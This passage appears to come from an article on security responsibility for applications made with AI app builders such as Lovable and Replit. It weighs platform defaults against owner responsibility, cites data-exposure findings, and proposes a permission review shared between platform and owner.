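Lovable leaves it to customers to act on its scan results, a position that SC Media notes drew criticism. According to TechRadar, Khan wanted platforms to scan applications and build stronger defaults into the code they generate.

There is a case for Lovable's view, because the owner chooses what the application does and whether to publish it, and no scan can determine who should be able to delete a grade. Albergotti also thinks a company could reasonably say it cannot take responsibility for securing its customers' applications.

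He objects that Lovable promised more. In April 2025 it told users that applications built with its service were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", even for people who know nothing about security. In the same series of posts it suggested a human security review for sensitive data. A customer who believed the first statement had little reason to pay for the review.

Amjad Masad, the head of Replit, argued that novices cannot be expected to audit security settings, and that a tool that makes publishing easy should also make it hard to expose data by accident. Replit is a competitor, but platforms control the defaults, such as whether a new application starts out public. Axios reports that the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible applications and other items made with tools from four companies, and that about 5,000 of these items contained sensitive corporate data.

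Alex Stamos, then head of security at SentinelOne, criticised the more basic choice to let users reach the database directly, because he thinks the odds of setting up the rules correctly are "extremely low". Albergotti instead proposes that the platform limit what an application can do while it runs in a restricted environment, and that the owner take over responsibility when they move it elsewhere.

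A platform and an application's owner could also share the review. The platform has the code and the database, so it can compute what each type of caller can do, which most owners cannot. It needs the owner to identify which of those permissions are wrong. The platform could therefore list the permissions and refuse to publish the application until the owner has responded to each one that applies to visitors. For the education application on Lovable, the list would have included "Visitors may delete accounts".
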